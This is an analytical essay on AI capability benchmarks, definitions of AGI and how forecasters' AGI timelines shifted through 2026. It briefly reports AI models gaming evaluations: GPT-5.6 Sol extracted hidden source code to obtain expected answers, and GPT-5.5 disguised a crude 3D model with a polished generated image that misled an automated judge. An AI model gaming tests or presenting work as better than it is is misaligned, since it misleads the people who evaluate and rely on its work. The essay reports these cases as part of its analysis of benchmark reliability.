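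The growth rate of METR's time horizons is more certain than their length. The pseudonymous blogger ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the analysis in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowing for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans, and the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. But if METR's programmers were consistently faster or slower than typical by as much as individuals differ from each other, every horizon would change by a factor of 2.3.

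A tenfold increase in time horizon is also harder to achieve at some lengths than at others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks taking people two to 30 minutes are almost equally difficult for AI systems, while beyond 30 minutes difficulty rises steadily with length. Going from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours. Part of the early progress from GPT-4 onward was within the easier range, so the later progress is more impressive than a straight line on the chart suggests.

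### Half the time, or four times out of five

An 80% success rate corresponds to (*t*/*h*)^*k* = 1/4, so the 80% horizon is *h* × 4^(−1/*k*). Mythos Preview's 80% horizon was a little over three hours, no more than a fifth of its 50% horizon. If the 50% horizon was exactly 16 hours, *k* is about 0.85, and the 99% horizon on the same curve is only about four minutes. That last figure is an extrapolation, because METR doesn't publish 99% horizons, which would require many more very short tasks. Still, someone who wants to use an agent's work without checking it needs a success rate closer to 99% than to 50%.

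A model's 50% horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time on average, but its success rate can vary widely between tasks of that length. On tasks close to its horizon, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and was inconsistent on the rest. If people can learn which tasks suit an agent, this makes it more useful than one that succeeds half the time on every task.

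Some recent models also cheat on evaluations. METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol before its release and reported that it had the highest detected cheating rate of any public model tested with the same basic software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. The model's estimated time horizon depended heavily on how METR treated such attempts.

### Test tasks and real tasks

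METR warns that an eight-hour horizon wouldn't mean AI could automate every job. Its human testers are more like new hires than experienced staff, because they don't know the project. Its tasks are self-contained, with clear instructions, whereas most jobs involve other people and results that no program can score. The horizon also differs greatly between kinds of work. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) found exponential growth in other areas too, including self-driving and operating a computer through its screen, but from different starting points.

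Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that the graph is almost uninformative about automation because its tasks are unrealistic and its sample of human testers is small and biased. In *The latest AI scaling graph* (2025), Marcus praised METR's careful set of problems but thought it was a mistake to measure their difficulty by how long people take. Within software, the time people take predicts fairly well where agents fail, so Marcus's objection is stronger when people apply the graph to other work.

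By November 2026 there was some evidence from real work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam used data that Google and OpenAI had released about tasks their own staff gave to agents. He estimated that agents reached 80% success only on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI estimate can be roughly checked by fitting METR's formula to the October success rates of OpenAI's agents (46% on two-to-four-hour tasks and 35% on four-to-eight-hour ones), using the midpoint of each range as the task length. This gives a 50% horizon of about 2.2 hours and an 80% horizon of about 16 minutes. The close agreement is partly luck, because Naam also adjusted for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools.

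These horizons are about one-seventh and one-eleventh as long as the ones METR measured for Mythos Preview, an older model. Naam compares them with his estimates for newer models on METR's scale and gets a 33-fold gap for OpenAI. Some of this gap comes from whose working time is used to measure a task's length. An expert who knows the project can be up to ten times as fast as METR's testers, so the same job counts as a shorter task inside a company. That could explain much of the gap at 50% success, but probably not all of it at 80%.

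METR added longer and more open-ended tasks in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises MIT Technology Review's coverage, reports that time horizons kept growing exponentially on tasks a program can check. But when models designed new AI evaluations, METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. The best recent models were "borderline above the bar" on this task, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) points out that the doubled pace of progress METR found at Anthropic also came from well-specified tests. It therefore does not measure how quickly judgement is improving.

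### FrontierMath Tier 4

Machines have gone furthest past ordinary human ability in mathematics. Tier 4, the hardest part of the FrontierMath benchmark, consists of research-level problems that few professional mathematicians could solve outside their own specialty. When Epoch AI launched it in July 2025 with 50 problems, the best model solved about 5%. In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected set of 43 and then solved the last problem that no AI had solved, as QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). Epoch AI declared the tier saturated, meaning that scores are now too close to the maximum to distinguish the best models.

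This shows that such systems can handle more than routine mathematics. But each problem has a definite answer that a program can check, and somebody had already decided the question was worth asking. Saturation therefore shows little about whether a model could choose a research topic or recognise a failing project. It also counts for little under Nilsson's criterion, since hardly anyone earns a living by solving problems like these.

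### Paid work

The Remote Labor Index is a more direct test of Nilsson's criterion. It contains 240 real freelance projects in 23 fields, including architecture, video animation and data analysis, according to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index*. Scale AI, which developed the index with the Center for AI Safety, reports that the median project took a professional about 11.5 hours and paid $200. An agent gets the client's brief and files. Human judges compare its work with the professional's and count the project as automated if they think a paying client would accept the agent's version as at least equally good.

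The best agent completed 2.5% of projects when the index came out in late 2025. In July 2026, the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported 6.3% for GPT-5.5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 15.8% for Claude Fable 5. Fable 5's score represents 38 projects and has a margin of error of nearly five percentage points. Fable 5 had a budget of $150 per project instead of $50 because it costs more to run. Newer models have come out since July and may well do better.

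The agents did about as well on projects that had taken people a long time as on shorter ones, so length was not what made the projects hard. This supports Marcus's objection outside software. Current models could finish in minutes some digital art that would take a person hours, but they couldn't transcribe music or test a real-time game by playing it. For a bathroom redesign, GPT-5.5 submitted a crude, misshapen 3D model alongside an attractive picture made with an image generator. An automated judge gave GPT-5.5 17.9%, almost three times its real score, because catching such tricks requires opening the files in professional software.

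OpenAI's GDPval, from September 2025, gives much higher scores. Its tasks come from 44 occupations, and experienced professionals compare the AI's work with a human expert's without knowing which is which. In the first results, Claude Opus 4.1 matched or beat the expert 47.6% of the time, and OpenAI reported 70.9% for GPT-5.2 that December. On a newer OpenAI version of GDPval with longer projects, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 6.2 points above its predecessor, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026).

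GPT-5.2 scored 70.9% on GDPval but only 2.5% on the Remote Labor Index, probably mainly because the two tests cover different types of work. Most GDPval tasks end in a document, spreadsheet or set of slides, which a model can produce by writing text and code, while many of the Index's freelance projects require video, sound or 3D software. Either test alone would give a distorted view of how well AI can do paid work.

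Both also leave out much of what employees do. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) argues that even high scores wouldn't mean AI could replace whole professions, because the tasks are so self-contained. But AI can be useful without taking over a whole project. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026), experienced workers evaluated AI performance on more than 6,000 text tasks from ordinary occupations. The study found that AI had improved gradually across a wide range of tasks, with little sign of sudden jumps in a few of them.

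Nilsson's standard requires a machine to do most of the tasks people do for pay, so office work may not be enough. Jonathan Dingel and Brent Neiman estimated in 2020 that people could do 37% of American jobs entirely from home, and that these jobs paid 46% of all wages. A machine that could do only these jobs, even perfectly, would therefore cover less than half of jobs and less than half of wages. It might still be able to do most tasks, because nurses and builders have paperwork too, but no system is close to doing all remote work perfectly.

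### Research without a fixed answer

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the questions behind two unpublished papers for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The agents did all the engineering themselves, but the papers' authors rejected both results. A repeat of one case with GPT-5.6 Sol had a similar outcome. Two cases are too few to estimate a success rate, and the authors were judging rival answers to their own questions. The cases do show that a system can carry out experiments from start to finish without producing research that specialists accept.

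METR also measured how much research progress AI agents make for a given sum of money, using a public contest in which entrants try to train a small language model as fast as possible. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that human contributors needed about 16 hours, or roughly $2,500 at METR's assumed wage, for each 1% gain in speed. METR gave agents up to $10,000 per attempt and let them start from a highly optimised version. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 made genuine gains of about 1% and 1.5%, while two older models made none. METR estimated that the agents were better value than people only up to budgets of between $0 and $3,300, depending on the model. The contest's maintainer thought about 70% of the agents' ideas were usable in principle, though many were unoriginal.

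In the autumn, AI agents at OpenAI had a success rate of 69% on communication tasks, 58% on analysis and 43% on building research infrastructure, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*. The agents sometimes appeared to have finished a job but left mistakes that took people a lot of work to fix.

### Firms and jobs

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) estimates that generative AI reached about 53% of the population within three years, faster than the personal computer or the internet, and that its annual benefit to American users, beyond what they pay, is $172 billion. These figures show that the systems are useful, but not that they are close to human-level competence, since people also get a great deal of value from search engines.

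Companies' results are less dramatic. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* found that 40% of firms with revenue above $1 billion were expanding their use of agents, up from 27% a year earlier, but the share of firms reporting any effect on profits stayed at 37%. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and downloads did not rise correspondingly (described in MIT Sloan, *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*, 2026). Much of the extra code seems to be held up where people still have to decide what to build, check the code or find users.

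Some of the delay may have nothing to do with ability. *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it* (Faster, Please!) argues that a new record on METR's graph won't by itself persuade companies to hand over control. This matters more for forecasts of economic change than for Nilsson's criterion, which concerns what machines could do.

AI may already be affecting jobs. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen reported in August 2026 that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers, although they saw no widespread displacement. American companies attributed more than 100,000 job cuts to AI in the first half of the year, according to figures from the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas in the Center for AI Safety's *The AI Wage Loss Dashboard Is Live*. That is about 1% of all layoffs in a typical half-year. Some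 companies may blame AI rather than admit that they hired too many people, and others may have cut jobs because of AI without saying so.

### What the systems still lack

The most commonly cited gap is learning from experience. A model's parameters normally stay fixed after release. The model can use whatever is in its input, and developers let agents save notes for later, but doing a job for six months doesn't change the network. In 2025, Dwarkesh Patel compared this to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away at the first mistake and giving the next one written notes, which would never be good enough for that student to play well.

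Notes and very long inputs can still partly replace memory. Astra's scores on the ARC-AGI-3 games rose sharply when software let it keep its earlier reasoning. But those games are short compared with a job, where an employee gradually learns which colleagues to ask and what a particular client dislikes, and may not be able to write it all down.

Consistency is a separate problem. OpenAI gave GPT-6.2 Astra five attempts at each question in a test on spreadsheets and business reports, and reported that it answered 62.5% of the questions correctly every time. Its accuracy on a single attempt would be about 91% if every question were equally hard and the errors were independent (0.91⁵ ≈ 0.62), but 62.5% if it always failed on the same questions. Failing on the same questions would be easier to manage, because people could learn which ones to answer themselves. Agents are also poor judges of their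 own work. The Center for AI Safety got better results by having a second agent act as a demanding client and send the work back for revision.

Physical skill is probably the largest gap. No robot is known to have made coffee in a stranger's kitchen under the Knoxville rules, and household robots remain slow and unreliable.

### The case that human-level intelligence is already here

In the February 2026 *Nature* article *Does AI already have human-level intelligence? The evidence is clear*, Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks of the University of California, San Diego, argued that machines already have general intelligence. They think general intelligence requires enough breadth and depth across many kinds of thinking, as people have. They don't think it requires perfection or mastery of every field, since people make mistakes and no one has mastered every field.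 They also think an intelligent system doesn't have to resemble a human or have a body.

Chen and colleagues also appeal to how we judge each other. We infer another person's understanding from what that person says and does, without looking inside their brain. They think the same standard should apply to language models, because the models can hold conversations, solve new problems and write working programs. They regard many objections as demands we would never make of a person. Their case has become stronger since February, because models have improved at unfamiliar puzzle games and research mathematics, two areas where critics could point to clear failures.

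The weakest part of the argument is its comparison of machines with individual people. No person can do everything, but almost anyone can learn a new routine over a few weeks and remember it. A machine may lack this ability even if it knows more than any person.

### The case that they are partway there

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks et al., 2025) tries to measure such gaps. It defines AGI as AI that matches the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. Its score covers ten areas of ability, each worth ten points, and excludes physical skills. The areas come from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, which psychologists developed from decades of human test results.

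| Area | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning on new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving memories accurately | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

The total rose by 30 points in 29 months. At that rate it would reach 100 in early 2029, but the extrapolation is unreliable because the memory-storage score did not rise at all. The models of late 2026 would surely score higher than GPT-5 in reasoning and probably in vision. But a model that couldn't store new memories would score at most 90, and Hendrycks and colleagues say such a system would have a kind of amnesia. They also warn that long inputs and search tools can hide this weakness.

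People with amnesia are a difficult case for both definitions. Brain surgery in 1953 left Henry Molaison unable to form lasting memories of events, yet his measured intelligence stayed normal. Chen and colleagues could reasonably say that he was still generally intelligent. But he needed care for the rest of his life and couldn't have held most jobs, so he wouldn't have met Nilsson's standard. Whether a machine with the same disability has human-level intelligence depends on which definition we use.

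### The case against

Marcus, one of Hendrycks's many co-authors, doubts that today's systems are close to AGI, and in September 2026 he rejected claims that Astra had reached it. He has long argued that neural networks imitate patterns well but fail unpredictably on unfamiliar cases because they lack a reliable model of the world. He thinks they need to be combined with explicit rules and symbols. The results on real tasks at OpenAI and the mediocre Remote Labor Index scores fit his view. The mathematics results fit it less well, because many of the problems were new and difficult, and correct answers required long chains of sound reasoning.

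At the end of 2024, Marcus also bet Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, that AI would be able to do fewer than eight of ten agreed tasks by the end of 2027. The tasks include following the plot of a new film, mastering almost any new video game within hours, and writing 10,000 lines of code without errors, but also writing Pulitzer-calibre books, writing Oscar-calibre screenplays and making Nobel-calibre discoveries. Very few people could do even one of those last three, so Marcus could win the bet even if AI were better than most people at most things.

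Yann LeCun, who helped invent modern neural networks, thinks language models are useful but will never lead to human-level intelligence. He calculates that a four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours and has taken in roughly two million bytes a second through the eyes. The total is about 10¹⁴ bytes, as much data as all the text used to train a large language model. He concludes that a machine can't learn how the world works from text alone. In late 2025 he left Meta to start a company that builds world models, networks that learn to predict how a situation will change.

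LeCun has also argued that errors accumulate when a model writes one token at a time. If each token has a 1% chance of going irrecoverably wrong, the chance of getting through 500 tokens is 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or less than 1%. The calculation is right, but models trained by reinforcement learning often notice and correct their mistakes, so most errors aren't irrecoverable. His argument about the physical world has held up better, since robots and video models still handle it poorly. But developers already train their models on images and video too, and if AI systems could do physical work competently, that wouldn't necessarily prove that language models were a dead end.

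LeCun dislikes the term AGI because he considers human intelligence highly specialised. Hassabis replied in December 2025 that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence, the ability to do anything. Hassabis calls human intelligence general only in the sense that people can learn an enormous variety of things.

### Where they disagree

Much of the dispute over whether AGI has arrived comes from different definitions.

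| Definition | Late 2026 | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues: enough breadth and depth of thinking | Met, in their view | Strong results across many subjects |
| Hendrycks and colleagues: a well-educated adult's cognitive abilities | Not met | Long-term memory |
| Legg's minimal AGI: no gaps in what people can typically do | Not met | Learning on the job; fast, unfamiliar games |
| Nilsson: most tasks people do for pay | Not met | Physical work and many freelance projects |
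| OpenAI's Charter: outperforming people at most economically valuable work, with high autonomy | Not met | The same, and agents' need for supervision |
| AI Impacts' HLMI: every task, better and more cheaply | Clearly not met | Robotics alone rules it out |

Chen and colleagues could accept every "not met" in this table without changing their minds, because they think a system can be intelligent without physical skill and despite gaps in its abilities. Disagreement over what intelligence requires also helps explain why 22% of respondents to the October 2026 Cybernews poll said AGI exists, while others with access to the same systems thought it was years away.

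Other disagreements are factual. Naam disagrees with *AI 2027* about how quickly progress on checkable tasks carries over to ordinary work, and more data from companies should show which is right. Marcus and LeCun expect some of the remaining weaknesses to persist until researchers change the systems' basic design, while many people at AI companies expect more training and better tools to remove them.

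A company could test whether an agent's notes can replace learning by giving the agent and a new employee the same job for six months, with the same feedback, and comparing how much each improved. If the agent improved as much as the employee, Hendrycks and colleagues would have less reason to treat fixed parameters as a disability. If it still needed the same corrections in the sixth month as in the first, it would be a poor substitute for the employee, even with a perfect score in mathematics.

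## How forecasters have changed their dates

Since the start of 2025, several well-known forecasters have moved their dates for AGI by years, and some have moved them both earlier and later. Whether a change was reasonable depends on what the forecaster had learned. Every forecaster learns at least that another year has passed without AGI, and an old formula shows how much that alone should change a forecast.

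### What a year without AGI is worth

The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace devised the formula for questions such as whether the sun will rise tomorrow. Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, applied it to AGI. Suppose that each year since 1956, when AI research began in earnest, was a trial with the same unknown chance of success, and that at the start every value of that chance was equally likely. After *n* failures, Laplace's rule puts the chance of success next year at 1/(*n* + 2). The chance of *m* more failures in a row is

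(*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2) × (*n* + 2)/(*n* + 3) × … × (*n* + *m*)/(*n* + *m* + 1) = (*n* + 1)/(*n* + *m* + 1),

so the chance of success within *m* years is *m*/(*n* + *m* + 1).

In 2010, after 54 years of failure, the chance of AGI within ten years was 10/65, or about 15%. By 2026, after 70 years of failure, it had fallen only three percentage points, to 10/81, or about 12%. The median date moved 32 years over the same period, from 2065 to 2097, because the chance reaches one half only after as many further years as there have been failures, plus one. We should therefore expect a receding date from someone who knows only that AGI hasn't arrived, but it reflects worse on a forecaster who claims to know how to build it.

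An obvious flaw in Laplace's rule is that it gives AGI a 50% chance of arriving in the first year of research and a 91% chance within ten years. Davidson replaced the 50% with a figure based on past cases, such as ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field set out to build. He favoured a figure between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100. If the first year's chance is 1 in 300, the next year's chance after *n* failures is 1/(*n* + 300). The probability of AGI between the end of 2020 and the end of 2036 then falls from 20% to 4%. Further years without AGI also lower the forecast even less, with the ten-year chance falling only from 2.8% in 2010 to 2.6% in 2026.

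Davidson also tried counting increases in research effort or computing power as trials, instead of calendar years. Both were growing fast, so the years to 2036 would contain many trials, and the estimates rose to 8% using research effort and 15% using computing power. He then combined the versions, gave some weight to AGI being impossible, and arrived at 8% by 2036, though he found anything from 1% to 18% plausible. He defined AGI as programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost.

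This calculation leaves out most of the evidence people argue about. Davidson imagined someone who went into isolation in 1956 and heard only once a year how much research and computing power had gone into AI, and that AGI still didn't exist. They wouldn't know that GPT-3 could learn a task from a few examples, or that robots couldn't make coffee in a stranger's kitchen. The 8% is a starting point to be combined with that evidence. But the passage of time alone can't explain why a forecaster changes a date by several years within a few months. Either the evidence about machines has changed, or the forecaster has changed the method or the question. Cotra's 2022 revision involved all three.

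### Metaculus and the LEAP panel

Metaculus has two long-running questions about AGI, and people often confuse them. The user Anthony (2020) opened the easier one in January 2020. Its criteria are weaker than its original title, *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised*, suggests, and Metaculus now calls the system "weakly general". The system must pass a fairly easy Turing test, solve puzzles about what pronouns refer to, do well at school mathematics, and learn to explore *Montezuma's Revenge* in under 100 hours of play.

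Metaculus opened the harder question, *When will the first general AI system be devised*, in August 2020. According to a copy of the question on a prediction market, a single unified system must reliably pass a two-hour Turing test in which judges ask difficult questions and can send pictures and sound. It must also assemble a model car from instructions and score highly on tests of knowledge and programming.

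When the harder question was new, forecasters expected to wait decades. By February 2025 the median was April 2030. By the end of October it had moved more than three years, to June 2033, with the middle half of the probability between 2028 and 2045. The eight months that passed without such a system can explain only a small part of that. The criteria had not changed, so most of the shift must have come from forecasters changing their minds or new people joining. Longterm Wiki recorded a median of September 2032 in March 2026, and in July it was October 2032. The median for the weakly general system was then August 2028, so confusing the two questions can give the false impression that the forecast moved by four years.

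The forecast date for the harder question barely changed in the first half of 2026, while coding agents improved quickly. One reason may be that the question requires the AI to assemble a model car, and better coding agents don't bring a robot with the necessary dexterity much closer.

The LEAP experts gave a much later date in the spring of 2026. AGI here means a system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. Assuming that happens, the experts' median year was 2050 and the superforecasters' was 2047. Reports often leave out this condition. The experts' unconditional chance by 2050 is roughly 0.8 × 0.5 = 40%, so their unconditional median is later than 2050.

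### Kokotajlo and Lifland

Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, two of the people behind *AI 2027*, expect AGI much sooner than the LEAP panel does, even though their definition is at least as demanding. What they call Top-Expert-Dominating AI, or TED-AI, must match the top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) lists the two forecasters' median dates since 2018. The project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that both medians then moved about a year and a half earlier, and the table's last row includes this change.

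| When they made the forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | About 2070 | No record |
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| 2022 | 2027 (December) | 2050 (July) |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 |

The early figures are rough. Kokotajlo's 2070 date was inferred from the 30% chance he gave to human-level machines by 2040, and his November 2020 forecast of 2030 was for a "point of no return", not AGI.

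Lifland moved his date from 2060 to 2050 because of new evidence, after he and other forecasters badly underestimated the MATH and MMLU scores in Steinhardt's contest. He no longer remembers exactly why he moved to 2038, or why he moved to 2035 in mid-2024, but he thinks the move to 2035 came at least partly from spending time with people who had earlier dates. They may have given him good arguments, or he may just have felt social pressure.

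In 2025, both men moved their dates later. Kokotajlo went from 2027 to 2028, mainly because of an argument by Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic that an AI system has several gaps to cross between high benchmark scores and real work. He suspected that slowing gains from pretraining, the stage in which models learn from text, had made him more receptive to the argument. By November he also thought events were moving more slowly than in *AI 2027*. Lifland's move from 2031 to 2035 had more to do with method. He corrected errors in the old model and then factored in early results from a new one, though he also gave weight to METR's finding that AI had slowed programmers down.

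Press reports made the shift to later dates look much larger than it was. Kokotajlo's median was 2028 when *AI 2027* came out and December 2030 in January 2026, but *Former OpenAI Researcher Pushes AGI Back to 2034* (Voss, 12 October 2026) reported that he had moved it from 2027 to 2034 that January. AI Futures Project had already corrected similar mistakes in the *Guardian*, the *Independent* and other papers. Journalists had compared the scenario's most likely year with a new model's output, and had mistaken the default settings on the model's website, which were Lifland's, for Kokotajlo's. Voss's article was also nine months out of date, because Kokotajlo had been moving his forecast earlier since the spring.

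Much of the April change concerned a nearer milestone, the Automated Coder, defined as the point where an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. Kokotajlo's median for it moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. Both forecasters shortened their estimates of the doubling time in METR's time horizons, from 5.5 months to 4 and 4.5 months, because new models had kept to the faster trend.

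Kokotajlo also lowered the 80% time horizon that he thought an Automated Coder would need, from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. This shortens his forecast by about 1.6 doublings, or six months at his new rate. So a good part of his change came from his judgement of how long a horizon an Automated Coder needs, which is harder to check than the horizon a model has reached.

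By August the group had a second method, which avoids guessing the necessary horizon. It starts from how much AI speeds up programmers at AI companies, and assumes that the excess over normal speed grows exponentially. AI Futures Project gives Kokotajlo's estimates as a present speedup of 2, a doubling time of five months for the excess, and a speedup of 20 for an Automated Coder. The excess must then grow from 1 to 19, which takes

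log₂ 19 × 5 ≈ 21 months,

and leads to spring 2028. The answer depends heavily on the starting point. If the speedup was only 1.04, the lowest figure Kokotajlo thought reasonable, the same sum gives spring 2030. Anthropic employees had estimated 4, with the excess doubling about every 3.6 months, and that gives mid-2027.

A third method, based on AI companies' revenue, gave a similar date. Kokotajlo was struck by the agreement and became somewhat more confident. I give the agreement little weight, because the same people chose the inputs to all three methods and acknowledge that they may have been unconsciously biased towards their existing views.

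Before the August update, the authors had not agreed on whether their forecasts should allow for governments or companies slowing AI down. In that update, they chose to forecast what will happen if development goes as fast as is technically feasible. This change can make a date earlier without any new evidence, and a deliberate slowdown would make the forecast impossible to score. Goertzel's condition, "if we really try", had the same scoring problem, although a pause is easier to verify than a lack of effort.

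### The November revision

Less than three months later, METR's report on Anthropic led to the group's largest recent change. Lifland moved his median for another milestone, the Superhuman AI Researcher, from about 2030 to 2027. This milestone arrives roughly when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. The group now gives TED-AI a 35% to 65% chance of arriving before 2028.

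Lifland and colleagues reached these dates in several ways. Extending recent progress in research taste in a straight line gives July or September 2027, and extending employees' own estimates of how much AI helps them gives mid-2028. The researchers also ran their main model many times and kept only the runs in which AI had sped up progress by 1.7 times in November 2026. The median date in those runs was February 2027, but it moved later when they also required a speedup of only 1.2 times in May, because that ruled out many of the fastest runs.

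This is a response to new evidence, but the evidence is shaky. The group calculated the 1.7 from METR's rough estimates, then treated it as a measurement by selecting runs that matched it. Such a speedup was very unlikely under their model, so the result should reduce confidence in both the model and the estimate. Lifland and colleagues call their attempt to explain the model's failure highly preliminary.

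In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz agreed with the direction of the change but put the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He would be surprised, but not shocked, if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028.

*What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (Wiblin, 2026) describes how quickly opinion turned. Earlier in the year, Wiblin had published an explanation of why people's dates were getting later, but that trend changed just as he was finishing the research. He still lists four reasons AGI could be a long way off.

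The choice of milestone matters even within this small group of forecasters. One commenter on the *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* first placed his views between Kokotajlo's and Lifland's. When he checked his numbers, he found that his dates were close to Lifland's for both milestones, but a little earlier for the Automated Coder and later for TED-AI. He said his views were not very stable on reflection, so a change of a few months in a forecast like his may not be meaningful.

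### Hassabis and Legg

Hassabis's AGI forecast moved earlier, although it was not based on a published model. Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026) reports that in December 2025 he thought AGI was five to ten years away. By May 2026 he expected it around 2030, and in October he told *The Wall Street Journal Magazine* that it was two to three years away. The latest year in his range fell from 2035 to 2029 in ten months. The Free Press Journal (2026) warns that news outlets give different versions of his earlier forecasts, so exactly how they changed is uncertain.

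Hassabis's definition of AGI seems to have changed less than his date. At Davos in January, he required physical intelligence and every human cognitive ability, including the ability to invent a theory like general relativity or a new genre of art. He has proposed testing for AGI by training a system only on what people knew in 1911 and checking whether it can work out general relativity. The October profile again describes the full range of human cognition but doesn't mention physical skill. Dropping that requirement would by itself bring the date forward.

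Part of his new confidence comes from agents. But in April he had named learning from experience, memory and consistent reasoning as unsolved problems, and the systems of late 2026 still have trouble with all three, so his October date depends on researchers solving them soon. He has also acknowledged that he sometimes uses urgent language to make governments and economists pay attention, which is a reason to treat small changes in his wording with caution.

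In *Sir Demis Hassabis vs Sir Demis Hassabis*, Marcus (2026) compares Hassabis's January forecast with the one Hassabis gave at Stanford a few months later, which was 2030, give or take a year. Marcus shares Hassabis's definition of AGI, but he sides with the January forecast and doesn't expect AGI this decade.

Legg's forecast has hardly changed since 2009. In October 2023 he still gave AGI a 50% chance of arriving by 2028 and said he would not be surprised if it hadn't, according to *谷歌 DeepMind 联合创始人：到 2028 年人类有 50% 的可能实现 AGI*, on the Chinese technology site IT之家. He gave the same odds in late 2025.

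Legg in effect revised his forecast by keeping the date at 2028 for so long, because doing so implied that progress had gone better than he expected. The log-normal curve that fits his original forecast has a median at the start of 2027. If he had learned nothing by the end of 2025 except that AGI hadn't arrived, his median would have moved to late 2030.

Or he may have lowered his standard for AGI, since his early forecasts were for roughly human-level AGI and the recent one is for minimal AGI. The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028* reports that he expects full AGI three to six years after minimal AGI, so between about 2031 and 2034. If he originally meant something closer to full AGI, his date is now several years later.

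### People who moved later or stayed far out

Forecasters who become less optimistic get less attention, and many probably stop making forecasts. An online discussion, *Has anyone increased their AGI timelines?*, collected some examples. One participant had founded a company in 2016 to build safe AGI before 2030, then closed it after a couple of years of study convinced him that he was wrong. Another had expected fully self-driving cars by 2023 and moved his date later when that looked unlikely. A third had become sceptical because so much money was going into larger neural networks and so little into new methods. The participants were answering a request for such stories, so their answers don't show how common these changes are.

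Another participant had expected AGI in 2025 and later changed the date to about 2030. Extending the pattern, he predicted that in 2032 he would be expecting it in late 2033. This assumes that AGI won't have arrived by then, and if it hasn't, almost any forecaster's median should move later.

Rodney Brooks, who objected to Sutton's essay, has kept his forecasts distant. In January 2018 he published a list of dated predictions, which he has reviewed every New Year since. He expected a robot that seems as intelligent and attentive as a dog in 2048 and, no earlier than 2050, one that understands people as well as a six-year-old does. He argues that people wrongly assume a machine that does one task well has the general competence of a person who could do that task. The Knoxville tests support this argument, but they don't show that the missing abilities will take until 2050.

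Karpathy told Dwarkesh Patel in October 2025 that AGI was about a decade away. He meant a system that can do any economically valuable task at least as well as a person, although he was thinking mainly of work that doesn't require a body. One reason was that agents could not learn continually. Another came from his work on self-driving cars at Tesla, where getting from a demonstration that worked 90% of the time to 99% took about as much work as reaching 90%, and so did getting from 99% to 99.9%. If agents improve in the same way, a longer 50% time horizon is weak evidence about when companies will be able to leave them unsupervised. Karpathy would have more reason to move his date earlier if the 99% horizon were growing as fast as the 50% horizon.
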